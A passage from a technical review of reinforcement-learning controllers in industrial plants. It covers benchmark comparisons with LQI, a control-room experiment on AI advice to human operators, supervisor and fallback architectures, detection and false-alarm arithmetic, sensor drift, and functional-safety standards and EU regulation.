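| Underwater vehicle | 6.6 / 2.8 s | 15.2 / 1.7 | 25.3 / 15.9 dB |
| Real quadrotor | 3.6 / 3.0 s | 1.60 / 1.80 | not given |

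TD3 settled much faster on the reactor, but this is a smaller advantage than it seems. For a linear system without limits on its inputs, LQI minimises the shared cost by construction. Apart from small differences such as discounting, a faster response from a learned controller therefore reflects a different balance between speed and effort, not a better solution. An engineer could also make LQI faster by changing its weights. Agyei and colleagues used the same weights for every task and don't claim they were optimal.

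The neural network's extra speed may come with less tolerance for changes in the plant. Its gain margin is 2.5 dB, so control becomes unstable if the reactor responds about a third more strongly than expected, while LQI's 40 dB allows a factor of 100. Engineers commonly ask for at least 6 dB. A neural network doesn't have a single gain, so its margin is only approximate, but a difference this large is a concern for any plant whose behaviour changes with age or load.

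The learned controllers had their clearest advantage on the underwater vehicle, whose dynamics are nonlinear. TD3 cut the squared error by almost 90%, though it moved the rudder far more. When Agyei and colleagues added noise and disturbances, each learned controller moved the rudder more than 11 times as much in total as LQI did, which would wear out a real mechanism sooner. The table also makes TD3 look somewhat better than it typically was, because its settling time averaged 3.5 s over the five training runs, compared with 2.8 s for the best version.

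A harder test combined a turn large enough to drive the rudder to its limits with fast dynamics that were absent from the controllers' models. LQI oscillated with growing amplitude because its integral term kept accumulating an error that the rudder could not correct. All four learned controllers remained stable without having trained for these conditions, although they overshot by 20% to 58% and took 18 to 25 s to settle. But the LQI controller lacked the standard remedy of not accumulating error while the rudder is at its limit, and Agyei and colleagues caution that they did not compare the learned controllers with dedicated robust methods.

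After training in simulation, all the controllers completed a series of height changes on the real quadrotor, but they responded more slowly than in simulation. The rise time of TD-MPC2, an algorithm that plans with a learned model, rose from 0.21 to 0.80 s, while LQI's rose from 0.23 to 0.30 s. LQI had the lowest squared error on the hardware but the largest overshoot.

Training would have been unacceptable on real equipment. On the underwater vehicle, TD3 averaged 108 unstable episodes per training run, PPO about 1,100 and TD-MPC2 almost 4,000. Agyei and colleagues say their study's main omission is safety, since it had no supervisor and no constraints on exploration. They conclude that in standard regulation tasks the learned controllers did not perform significantly better than simple feedback with an integral term.

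### When a learned controller is worth its safeguards

These results are a reason not to replace a well-tuned feedback loop with a neural network. The loop costs little, engineers can calculate its margins, and any improvement has to justify the expense of a simulator, a supervisor and a fallback. Agyei and colleagues expect more value from learned controllers that make higher-level decisions while conventional ones handle the details, which is how BCOOLER saved energy. Bloor and colleagues describe a similar division for chemical processes, where a learned controller sets an economic schedule and model predictive control keeps the plant within its limits.

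Even at that level, learning is not always necessary. Bloor and colleagues point out that if a process settles much faster than prices or demand change, each choice of setpoints is a separate problem that ordinary optimisation can solve. Reinforcement learning becomes useful when one choice affects the options available later, such as when a plant stores heat or takes hours to change product.

The safeguards may also be worthwhile for the Japanese column, where no automatic controller worked, skilled staff had to run the column manually at all hours, and the plant already had interlocks and shutdown equipment. Adding a supervisor costs less where such protection exists, and the fallback has more time to act in a slow process than in a fast one.

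The savings also have to cover the cost of engineering at each site. Suppose a building's chiller plant uses 2 million kWh a year at $0.10 per kWh, for an annual bill of $200,000. Savings of 9% to 13% would be worth $18,000 to $26,000 a year, which would not pay for many weeks of specialists cleaning data, negotiating 83 limits and watching the controller. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale use depends on moving to new buildings without significant engineering work at each one. Their second installation went faster because they could reuse the checklist of data faults from the first, but they do not report what either installation cost.

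## Handing a disturbed plant to human operators: a control-room experiment

In many plants, and probably at the Japanese distillation column, the fallback is a human operator. According to Human Reliability's *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response*, one or two people in a control room often run an entire process plant. They watch the automatic controllers and step in when something goes wrong.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the weakness of this arrangement in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the work they understand and leave the rest to people, including the rare emergencies. Operators who seldom control the plant by hand lose the skill, yet they have to take over when the plant is harder to control than usual. They also need time to work out what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran processes by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes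 before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but operators who take over in an emergency cannot prepare this way.

The human-factors specialist Steven Shorrock explains that floods of badly prioritised alarms have stopped people from noticing the important ones in time. He lists the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven among the accidents in which alarm handling played a part.

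*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) examines whether advice from a learned controller helps a person deal with a disturbed plant. The person stayed in control throughout, and the learned controller only recommended settings. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports the same experiment with more of the statistical tests.

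### Three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant

The simulated plant makes 10,000 kg of formaldehyde solution an hour from methanol and air, and it has 80 alarms. Each participant faced three faults, in runs of 15 to 18 minutes:

- The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails. The pump keeps drawing methanol out, so the participant has to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand before the pressure falls too far.
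- The main nitrogen supply fails. The participant has to switch to a backup, which takes two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime.
- A temperature controller in the heat-recovery section fails, and adjusting the cooling water by hand doesn't help. The participant has to call a human supervisor, who sends someone to fix the fault. Until then the participant must keep the reactor from overheating while other alarms go off.

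Both groups had step-by-step procedures on a screen. The only difference was that one group also had a box of suggestions. Abbas and colleagues report 47 participants, but their groups of 23 without suggestions and 25 with them add up to 48, the total Mietkiewicz and colleagues report. Most were master's students in chemical engineering. On average they rated their familiarity with control rooms at 2 out of 5.

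The two groups were part of a larger study of 92 people, described in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024). Two further groups used paper procedures. Everyone trained for an hour before the hour of tests.

### From a fault to a recommended setting

The suggestions come from a *dynamic influence diagram*, which acts as the supervisor, and from learned agents, each specialising in one kind of fault. The diagram is a network of probabilities that links readings, faults, possible decisions and the costs of their outcomes. Mietkiewicz and colleagues built it mainly from the plant's physical equations. It predicts up to ten minutes ahead in one-minute steps.

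The diagram detects a fault when the readings don't fit together:

conflict = log [P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … / P(e₁, e₂, …)]

Here e₁, e₂ and so on are the readings. A positive result means the readings are less likely to occur together than if they were unrelated. Suppose automatic control is on 95% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 4% of the time, but both are true only 0.1% of the time. The fraction is 0.95 × 0.04 / 0.001, or 38, and its logarithm is about 3.6. The program then adds a possible fault, such as a failed control valve, to the readings. If the conflict becomes negative, the fault explains them.

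Next, the program compares the possible decisions by expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | readings)

U is the value of outcome h after decision a, and the sum covers all outcomes. For example, a tank explosion counts as a loss of about $1 million.

The diagram can recommend only a range of settings, because it divides each quantity into intervals. For the first fault it suggests a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 m³/h, and the learned agent, trained with TD3, narrows this to 5.6. If the agent's value lies outside the range, the participant sees only the range. This check screens out gross errors by the agent, but it would accept any value within the range, including 4.1 or 6.9.

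Modelling the whole plant was too much work, so Mietkiewicz and colleagues built the part of the model for the third fault specifically for that scenario. The experiment therefore tested advice on faults the designers had anticipated. It did not test how people cope when the advice is wrong or the system doesn't recognise the fault.

### How long people took to take over

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured how long participants took to switch from automatic to manual control, or to take the equivalent first step, and how long they took to make the required adjustment. The table gives averages for each group of 21 people, with standard deviations in brackets. The paper gives no unit, but seconds fit the length of the runs. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the advice had no effect.

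| Fault | Takeover, without / with advice | p | Adjustment, without / with advice | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 (46) / 107 (131) | <0.01 | 339 (150) / 259 (170) | 0.07 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 (80) / 63 (84) | <0.01 | 361 (103) / 155 (169) | <0.01 |
| Temperature control | 190 (117) / 117 (56) | 0.14 | 788 (208) / 680 (226) | 0.08 |

Advice clearly shortened the takeover for the first two faults. The paper gives no effect sizes, but the differences are about 1.7 and 2.5 pooled standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. For the third fault, neither difference is statistically clear. Some of the gain may come from earlier warning, because the suggestion box could identify a fault before the alarm sounded.

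The absolute times are harder to interpret. Neither paper defines when timing started, so the times may include some normal operation. The participants also knew that a fault was coming and had trained for it an hour earlier. An operator on a quiet night shift has neither advantage, though years of experience may make up for that.

The spread in takeover times matters as much as the average, because a plant that relies on a person needs a handover early enough for a slow response. Suppose a reactor warms by 2 kelvin per minute until someone takes over. At the average takeover times for the first fault, it would warm by 9.2 kelvin without advice and 3.6 kelvin with it. For a person one standard deviation slower than average, the figures are 10.7 and 7.9 kelvin. Advice therefore shortens the average takeover time by much more than it reduces the safety margin the plant needs, because some people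 still react late.

Faster reactions also did not clearly lead to safer outcomes. Abbas and colleagues recorded whether each run ended safely, with air in the tank, with a shutdown or with an overheated reactor, and found nearly the same results in both groups. Their overall performance grade favours the advised group, but it is based on recovery time, so it adds little independent evidence.

During the third fault, the agent's recommended cooling temperature kept swinging up and down. A program could follow these changes easily, but a person busy with other alarms could not. An agent trained to act directly may therefore give good commands that are hard for people to carry out. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the agent must take human delay into account.

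### Workload and awareness of the plant

The evidence that advice reduced workload is mixed. Participants completed the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six scales, after each run. The overall index did not differ clearly between the groups (p = 0.59). Frustration was lower with advice (p = 0.02), but with six scales, one such result could easily occur by chance.

The physical measurements are also inconclusive. In the first analysis, the advised group had a lower heart rate, but the difference was only borderline significant. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis for 41 participants, adjusting for each person's baseline, and found no significant difference in heart rate (p = 0.15), skin temperature or skin conductance. Pupils were 5% to 9% smaller with advice (p = 0.003),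 which suggests less mental effort.

The pupil result is the strongest sign of a lower workload, but pupils respond to light as well as workload, and the groups looked at different parts of the screen. The analysis also treats repeated runs by the same person as if they came from different people, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

The effect was clearer on *situational awareness*, a person's understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. Participants answered questions about the plant during each run and rated their own awareness afterwards. The advised group scored lower on the questions (p < 0.01), particularly on monitoring and intervention. The difference in planning was not significant. None of the ten self-ratings differed significantly between the groups, perhaps because participants didn't notice what they had missed.

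Abbas and colleagues contradict themselves about how advice affected awareness. They say in their discussion that awareness was lower with advice, but in their abstract and conclusion that it increased. The abstract of their earlier preprint, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, also claims an increase. The group tests support the discussion's account that awareness was lower.

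Mietkiewicz and colleagues suspect that participants relied too much on the advice. People who work through a procedure take longer but learn more about the situation. Eye tracking is consistent with this, because participants with advice looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures. Within the advised group, however, those who accepted more suggestions tended to have better awareness of the situation, so following advice does not always mean understanding less. Attentive people may both accept more suggestions and understand the situation better.

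The experiment did not test wrong advice. Lower awareness may do little harm when the advice is right, but it becomes dangerous when the operator has to notice an error and find another solution.

### When the person's state becomes an input to the supervisor

Abbas and colleagues propose reversing the usual handover from a learned controller to a person. Their system would monitor both the operator and the plant, and would offer to let the learned controller take over the recovery when it predicts that the operator is about to fail. In milder cases it could give more guidance, check the operator's actions or inform a human supervisor, although the researchers acknowledge that disclosing an operator's state raises ethical problems.

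The prediction comes from a hidden Markov model, as in the engine design, but here the hidden state is meant to show whether the person can cope. Abbas and colleagues trained it on the plant's readings, the alarms and the participants' actions, such as opening a procedure or switching to manual control. They chose three hidden states, one of which appeared in the runs of participants who failed. They report an accuracy of 95.8% for the third fault.

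The 95.8% figure calls for caution because the paper describes no test of the model on participants outside its training data, and with so few people, the figure could mean 46 correct out of 48. The paper also doesn't report the rates of missed detections and false alarms or the average warning time, although Abbas and colleagues say the model predicted failures well in advance.

It is also unclear how much the model has learned about people. Its inputs include the state of the plant, so it may partly be detecting an overheating reactor, whoever is in charge. Abbas and colleagues say they have yet to explore how predicted failure relates to workload and awareness.

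They made these predictions from recorded runs, and no participant was offered a takeover. The experiment tested only the suggestion box. The agents restored the plant when they controlled it in simulation, but those tests covered the faults they had trained on.

The proposal requires the operator's approval before the learned controller acts. This keeps a person responsible, but the request goes to someone the system has just classified as unable to cope, who may miss it. Amazu and colleagues observed that several participants did not notice a suggestion at first, and many forgot to press the button that acknowledged it, even though Abbas and colleagues had made the button blink. In the third scenario, the human supervisor told participants to deal only with the reactor alarm, but none managed to do so.

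The designers would therefore have to decide what happens if the operator doesn't answer. If the system treats silence as refusal, the learned controller stays off when the operator is most overwhelmed. If it treats silence as consent, the learned controller may take over without the operator noticing, and both may try to correct the same fault. A takeover also reduces the operator's practice, which may make the next takeover more likely.

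### Practice, earlier warning and advice

To counter the loss of skill, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift or, where this is impractical, train regularly on a simulator. Simulator training works for known faults, but nobody can program a fault they haven't foreseen. To handle unforeseen faults, operators need a general understanding of the plant, which situational awareness questions are meant to measure.

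Earlier warning gives operators time to build that understanding. The influence diagram forecasts ten minutes ahead, which is longer than the average takeover took in any of the three scenarios, so a reliable forecast could let operators plan the handover instead of taking over in an emergency. But Honeywell's *Best Practices for Information Presentation*, an older industry paper, points out that extra alarms are easy to add and may make operators less able to respond.

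A system that gives advice instead of acting automatically leaves the operator in control. Following the advice takes effort, as it did at Google's data centres, and in the formaldehyde plant it also reduced operators' awareness. Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend such advice mainly when there is too little time to follow the normal procedure. According to Amazu and colleagues, some participants already used it this way. Others stopped using it when it seemed to conflict with the procedure on the same screen.

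Part of the loss of awareness may come from the way a screen presents instructions rather than from AI. *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures* compared 46 people and found that those with paper procedures had slightly better awareness than those with digital ones. However, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission observed nuclear power plant crews in full-scale training simulations and found that computer-based procedures, together with better alarm and information displays, supported their performance and reduced their workload. Those crews worked as a team and knew their plant, while the students in the formaldehyde experiment worked alone after an hour of training. Professional operators may therefore respond differently to a learned agent's advice, and Abbas and colleagues say tests with them are a necessary next step.

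## What the switches guarantee, and on what conditions

When students with good advice recover a simulated plant, or a robot stays upright under its supervisor, the result is evidence of safety but not a guarantee. A *model-based guarantee* means that a system never crosses its limits as long as it behaves as its model predicts. A *probabilistic guarantee* puts an upper limit on the chance of a violation under stated conditions, usually with a level of confidence. A *test record* is only a count of violations in particular trials.

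For example, a reactor might have to stay below 365 kelvin. With a model-based guarantee, it stays below that limit whatever the learned controller does, unless the cooling is weaker than the model assumes. A probabilistic guarantee might be that, with 95% confidence, at most 1 batch in 1,000 exceeds the limit, provided future batches resemble the tested ones. A test record might be that all 100 tested batches stayed below the limit.

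A switching boundary derived from stability theory does not always guarantee safety. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* uses such a boundary for a balancing pendulum, but the supervisor doesn't predict the next state, so the evidence that the system is safe comes from tests. The paper acknowledges that its simulated checks of the boundary give no absolute guarantee either.

The cooling controller BCOOLER has a similar gap. It accepts an action if the average prediction plus one standard deviation is within the limit. If the prediction errors were normally distributed and the networks estimated their uncertainty correctly, an action that only just passed this test would still break the limit about 16% of the time.

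### The designs side by side

| Design | Default controller | Danger signal | Fallback | Limit on exploration | Evidence | Breaks down if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine replacement | Conventional ("hold") | Hidden state "near failure" | "Hold" | Learns only from recorded engine lives | Simulation | The supervisor misreads the state, or data are late or missing |
| Tennessee Eastman valve | PID | Hidden state with a low average value | PID alone | Correction active only in the abnormal state | Simulation | The correction is larger or faster than PID can offset |
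| RL-AR | Blend, at first almost all conventional | None; a learned weight for each situation | Model predictive control | Conventional weight stays high in rare situations | Simulation; proof about reward only | The predictive controller's model is wrong |
| Neural Simplex | Learned | Proposed action leads out of the recoverable region | Braking, or insulin pump off | Supervisor rejects unrecoverable actions | Proof, simulation | The model or a sensor is wrong |
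| Black-Box Simplex | Learned or otherwise unproven | New plan fails the check | Last plan that passed | Only checked plans run | Proof, simulation | Real disturbances exceed those in the model |
| Balancing pendulum | Learned | Instability index reaches 1 | Simple feedback | Training in simulation | Theory, hardware | One action carries the pendulum past the recoverable region |
| Real-DRL robot | Learned | Robot reaches the edge of an inner safe region | Model-based teacher | Student acts only in the inner region | Proof, simulation, hardware | The model's error exceeds its bound |
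| Shield | Learned | Action could lead to a broken rule | A permitted action | Shield forbids unsafe actions | Proof, simulation | The abstraction omits something the system can do |
| Recovery RL | Learned | Estimated risk exceeds a threshold | Learned recovery policy | The same switch | Simulation, hardware | The risk estimate is wrong in new situations |
| Building cooling | Learned | Limit exceeded, or no permitted action | Conventional rules | 5% of steps, within the limits | Operation | A sensor is wrong, or small violations do harm |
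| Distillation column | Learned | Not published, apart from interlocks | Not published | Training in a simulator | Operation | Not published |
| Control-room advice | Human operator | Readings that don't fit together | Human operator | Training in simulation | Experiment with people and a simulated plant | The fault is new or the advice is wrong |

The two learned controllers tested in working plants have no published safety proof. The designs with proofs have run only in simulation or on small machines. No design in the table has a probabilistic guarantee that covers the controller, supervisor and fallback together. Recovery RL estimates the probability of violation with a neural network, but there is no bound on the network's error.

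Several of the supervisors are also trained on data. The hidden Markov models, the risk network and BCOOLER's prediction networks can all be wrong in unfamiliar situations, just like the learned controllers they are meant to monitor.

### Missed detections and false alarms

Suppose a plant has ten dangerous events a year. Its supervisor misses 2% of them, and its fallback fails in 1% of the cases in which the supervisor calls on it. The number of events without protection is

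10 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.30 a year

or about one every three years and four months. Missed detections account for 0.20 of this and the fallback for 0.10. Even a perfect supervisor would therefore leave one unprotected event every ten years.

False alarms are much more common. If the supervisor checks the plant every hour, it makes about 8,750 checks a year when nothing is wrong. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it makes 88 needless switches and 9.8 correct ones, so only about one alarm in ten is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.11%.

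Operators therefore need to know more than the two error rates. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance on using AI in the computers that run physical equipment. It advises plants to work out the ratio of false alarms to real ones. Abbas and colleagues published neither error rate for their engine and chemical-plant supervisors, so nobody can calculate this ratio for those systems.

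A needless switch can also be dangerous because it disturbs the plant. If one in 200 needless switches caused a dangerous upset, there would be 0.44 such upsets a year, more than the 0.30 events that the supervisor and fallback fail to stop. In that plant, reducing false alarms would improve safety more than improving detection would.

People also respond less reliably to alarms that are usually false. CISA warns that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. Suppose the switch needs an operator's approval, and the operator dismisses 5% of real alarms because nine out of ten alarms have been false. Unprotected events then rise from 0.30 to 0.78 a year.

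One remedy is to switch only after two flags in a row. If errors at successive checks were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about one a year. But the supervisor would miss 4% of dangerous events instead of 2%, unprotected events would rise to 0.49 a year, and every switch would come an hour later. Successive errors are also rarely independent. A healthy pump on a loose mounting vibrates too much at every check, so requiring a second flag would not prevent the false alarm.

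### Faults that nobody anticipated

A supervisor's 2% miss rate applies only to the kinds of danger used to measure it. The supervisor may miss a new kind of fault altogether, and a hidden Markov model is poorly suited to detecting one because it must assign every reading to one of its existing states.

For example, suppose an engine develops a fault that was absent from the training data. Under the model's two states, the resulting reading has a probability of one in a million for a healthy engine and one in a billion for an engine near failure. If "healthy" had a probability of 95% before the reading, Bayes' rule raises it to more than 99.99%, even though neither state explains the reading.

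The supervisor could catch this by also checking how likely the reading is in any state. The conflict measure in the formaldehyde experiment is one such check. If no known fault explains the conflict, the program can at least report that something is wrong.

Engineers can choose the false-alarm rate of such a check. For example, they can score 999 normal hours by how unusual their readings are, then flag a new hour if at most nine of those scores are at least as high as its own. A new normal hour is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This holds for any scoring method, even a poor one, as long as normal operation doesn't change.

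No similar calculation can bound the rate of missed detections, because a new fault can produce normal readings. If a crack in a pipe affects no sensor, the supervisor flags the cracked pipe as often as a sound one, 1% of the time. If half of a fault's readings are indistinguishable from normal ones, the supervisor can flag at most about 50.5% of the fault's readings. Adding a sensor might raise this limit, but better statistical analysis of the same readings can't.

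In the 2025 tests of the pendulum and the corridor rover, the supervisors monitored consequences, such as a leaning pendulum or a nearby obstacle. An advantage of this approach is that it works without identifying the cause. The pendulum's supervisor responded to a push in the same way as it would to a bad command from the network. The tests did not include a detector for unfamiliar inputs. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* lists such detectors, along with estimates of the network's uncertainty, as triggers to investigate later.

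Mao and colleagues used the same approach in 2025 for their walking robot, which withstood kicks and loads that were not part of its student's training. Agyei and colleagues reported in 2026 that four learned controllers stayed stable without a detector or a supervisor on an underwater vehicle with unfamiliar fast dynamics. These tests show that a system can sometimes survive unfamiliar conditions, but they don't measure how often a supervisor would recognise such conditions in advance. A plant needs that early recognition if the consequences appear too late for the fallback to act.

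### One sensor that misleads both controllers

The detection calculation also assumes that the supervisor's errors are independent of the cause of the danger. This is false if the learned controller and the supervisor read the same faulty sensor. If a temperature sensor reads 10 kelvin low, the learned controller reduces the cooling and the supervisor reports a safe temperature.

Suppose that one of the ten dangerous events each year comes from a shared sensor and that the supervisor always misses it. The other nine have the same error rates as before. The number of unprotected events becomes

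1 + 9 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 1.27 a year

which is more than four times the original figure. Reducing the ordinary miss rate from 2% to zero would only bring it down to 1.09.

The corridor rover's controllers and supervisor all rely on the same laser data. Its safety software reduces up to 300,000 laser points to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to either side. The supervisor uses these distances to limit the speed, and the neural network uses them to steer. The rover's camera is used only to recognise a printed code at the end of the course. Laser light largely passes through clear glass, so the network, the supervisor and the fallback could all miss a glass door.

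The rover's designers chose laser distances because they are more precise than distances estimated from camera images and can be processed without a neural network. But running the safety software in its own virtual machine does not help when the software receives the same wrong measurement as the network. A second sensor that works on a different principle, such as ultrasound for detecting glass, would help.

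### Drift as equipment ages

A supervisor that works well when installed may get worse without any sudden fault. CISA describes drift as a loss of accuracy when a model receives data unlike its training data, for instance after a change in the production process. Wear in the equipment and its sensors can have the same effect.

Suppose a pump's vibration averages 2.0 mm/s when healthy and 3.3 mm/s when near failure, with a standard deviation of 0.3 mm/s in both cases. The supervisor raises an alarm at 2.7 mm/s. If the readings follow a normal distribution, the false-alarm rate is about 1% and the miss rate is about 2%, as in the earlier example.

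If harmless aging raises the pump's normal vibration to 2.3 mm/s, the false-alarm rate rises to about 9%. With hourly checks, operators would notice about 800 needless switches a year.

A sensor that gradually comes to read 10% low is more dangerous because operators may not notice it. The supervisor then misses about 16% of dangerous events, and unprotected events rise from 0.30 to about 1.7 a year. The false-alarm rate also drops from 1% to about 0.04%, or four alarms a year, so the supervisor seems to operators to have improved.

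CISA recommends monitoring the outputs of AI systems, for example with a statistical check for outliers in a maintenance program's predictions. Such a check can find a sudden change but may miss a slow one if it compares new values only with recent ones. Engineers can detect slow drift by comparing sensor readings with fixed reference values, calibrating the sensor, or regularly testing the supervisor with a simulated fault.

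### What a clean record proves

Many of the results in the table rest on tests with no failures. Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large. This is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test doesn't show it.

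The following limits use the numbers of trials in the published tests.

| Record without a failure | Trials | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with its teacher, plotted episodes | 5 | 45% per episode |
| Engine replacement with the particle-filter method | 20 | 14% per engine |
| RL-AR, training episodes on each problem | 500 | 0.6% per episode |
| Insulin network after retraining | 1,000 | 0.3% per run |
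| Rover, control cycles finished in time | 3,000 | 0.1% per cycle |
| Pendulum, control cycles finished in time | 10,000 | 0.03% per cycle |
| Distillation column, if its 35 days had no incident | 840 hours | 0.0036 per hour |

The engine row covers the earlier method because the number of engines in SRLA's test is unknown. SRLA's limit would also be 14% if the test used 20 engines, and 26% if it used 10.

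A large number of test cycles can cover very little operating time. The pendulum's 10,000 cycles of 4 ms last 40 seconds, and the possible late-cycle rate of 0.03% would allow a late cycle about every 13 seconds. The rover's 3,000 cycles last five minutes, and their limit would allow one every 100 seconds. On the pendulum, a late cycle would cause a switch but not necessarily a fall.

The limit for the distillation column allows up to 31 incidents a year. The true rate is probably far lower, since the plant went on to use the controller for almost a year before formally adopting it. But Yokogawa published no count of incidents, so even the 35-day limit rests on the assumption that none occurred in that time.

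The same formula gives the evidence needed to support the rates in the detection arithmetic. A supervisor would have to detect 149 dangerous events in a row to establish a miss rate below 2% at 95% confidence, and the fallback would have to succeed 299 times in a row to establish a failure rate below 1%. At ten events a year, these tests would take about 15 and 30 years. A simulator could supply the events in an afternoon, but the results would apply only to the simulated plant.

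The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use. The 1,000 insulin runs all used the same simple patient model, so the limit of 0.3% does not apply to real patients. RL-AR's 500 episodes came from five training runs in which the policy kept changing, and episodes from the same run are likely to succeed or fail together. BCOOLER retrained every day, so its three months at each site combine the records of dozens of slightly different controllers, and strictly speaking, the count of trials should restart after each update.

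### What safety standards accept

For decades, engineers at industrial plants have had to decide how much to trust a protective system. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to process plants. Engineers estimate how much a protective function must reduce a risk, then assign the function a *safety integrity level* (SIL), which sets the highest permitted failure rate.

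| Level | Failures per demand, if demands are rare | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are frequent |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

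A demand is an event that requires the function to act, and "rare" means no more than once a year. The plant in the detection example has ten demands a year, so the hourly rates apply. Its supervisor and fallback fail in 3% of demands, which leaves 0.30 unprotected events a year. That is about 3.4 per 100,000 hours, more than three times the highest rate allowed for SIL 1. If demands were rare, the same 3% would fall within the SIL 1 range.

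To earn a safety integrity level (SIL), a system needs both a low failure rate and protection against *systematic* faults, such as a design error that produces the same wrong result whenever the same situation occurs. The standards address these faults by requiring a written specification, a traceable design and thorough checks at each stage of development. A neural network or a trained hidden Markov model fits this process poorly, because nobody can write down in advance what every combination of readings should mean, and the reasons for a particular output are hard to trace. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence as "not recommended" for correcting faults at SIL 2 and above.

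IEC 61511 also says that a safety function should not depend on the control system whose failure it guards against. The two may share a sensor only if the sensor's failure can't both cause the danger and disable the protection, or if other protection covers that case. A supervisor that reads the same sensors as the learned controller and runs on the same computer would have difficulty meeting these requirements.

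Designers can still treat the supervisor as part of the ordinary control system, but IEC 61511 then lets them claim a risk reduction of at most a factor of 10 for it, however well it performs in tests. The supervisor in the example reduces unprotected events from 10 a year to 0.30, a factor of 34.

Suppose the plant can tolerate one accident in 1,000 years from this cause, and a safety instrumented system backs up the supervisor. If the designers trusted the figure of 0.30 events a year, the safety instrumented system could fail on up to 1 in 300 demands. If they credited the supervisor with only a tenfold reduction, one event a year would reach the safety instrumented system, which could then fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands.

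The stricter limit helps protect against later changes, even if it seems wasteful before they happen. If designers relied on the 0.30 and the vibration sensor later drifted to read 10% low, about 1.7 events a year would reach the safety instrumented system. Accidents would then average one in about 180 years instead of one in 1,000. The drift might go unnoticed, because the supervisor would raise fewer alarms than before.

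A supervisor can be a braking-distance formula or a fixed pressure limit instead of a learned model, so engineers can specify, test and review it in the usual way. If it has its own sensors and hardware, it may qualify for a safety integrity level. The learned controller then doesn't need one, because the supervisor protects the plant against the controller's errors. This division follows the Simplex design, which keeps the complex controller outside the safety argument.

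### Technical guidance on functional safety and AI

The older standards give little detail on machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) describes the risks and available methods for three uses of AI. An AI system may perform part of a safety function, as a learned supervisor does. A conventional safety function may protect equipment that an AI system controls, as in a Simplex design with a simple monitor. Engineers may also use AI to design a safety function. As a technical report, the document sets no requirements that a product could meet.

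ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, it has the same scope, with specific details on machine learning. Voting and comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry for the project. A committee draft must go through further stages before publication, so designers could not yet rely on it as a finished specification then.

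### European law on machinery and AI

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The original text gave the date as 14 January, but a correction changed it a few days after publication, as IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains.

The regulation requires an independent body to assess six categories of high-risk machinery. According to a European Parliament summary, these include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. Cristal Standards (2025), a company that writes about product rules, points out that the regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. A supervisor that keeps learning in service clearly fits the description, but a hidden Markov model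 that engineers train once and then leave unchanged may not.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many safety components. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties and narrowed the definition of a safety component. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the new dates:

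- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems
- 2 August 2028 for AI systems that serve as safety components in products covered by EU product-safety law

Under the new definition, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, not only to optimise performance. A learned controller that saves cooling energy would therefore probably not have a safety function, but a learned supervisor that monitors for danger would. This is largely consistent with the Simplex principle, in which the safety of the whole system depends on the supervisor.

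The definition is harder to apply to the conventional-default design. The engine agent of Abbas and colleagues acts only near failure, both to use up the engine's remaining life and to avoid a breakdown. Whether it counts as a safety component could depend on which purpose its provider states. The Parliament's summary suggests a stricter reading than the regulation's recital, because it exempts performance optimisers only if their failure would pose no risk to health or safety.

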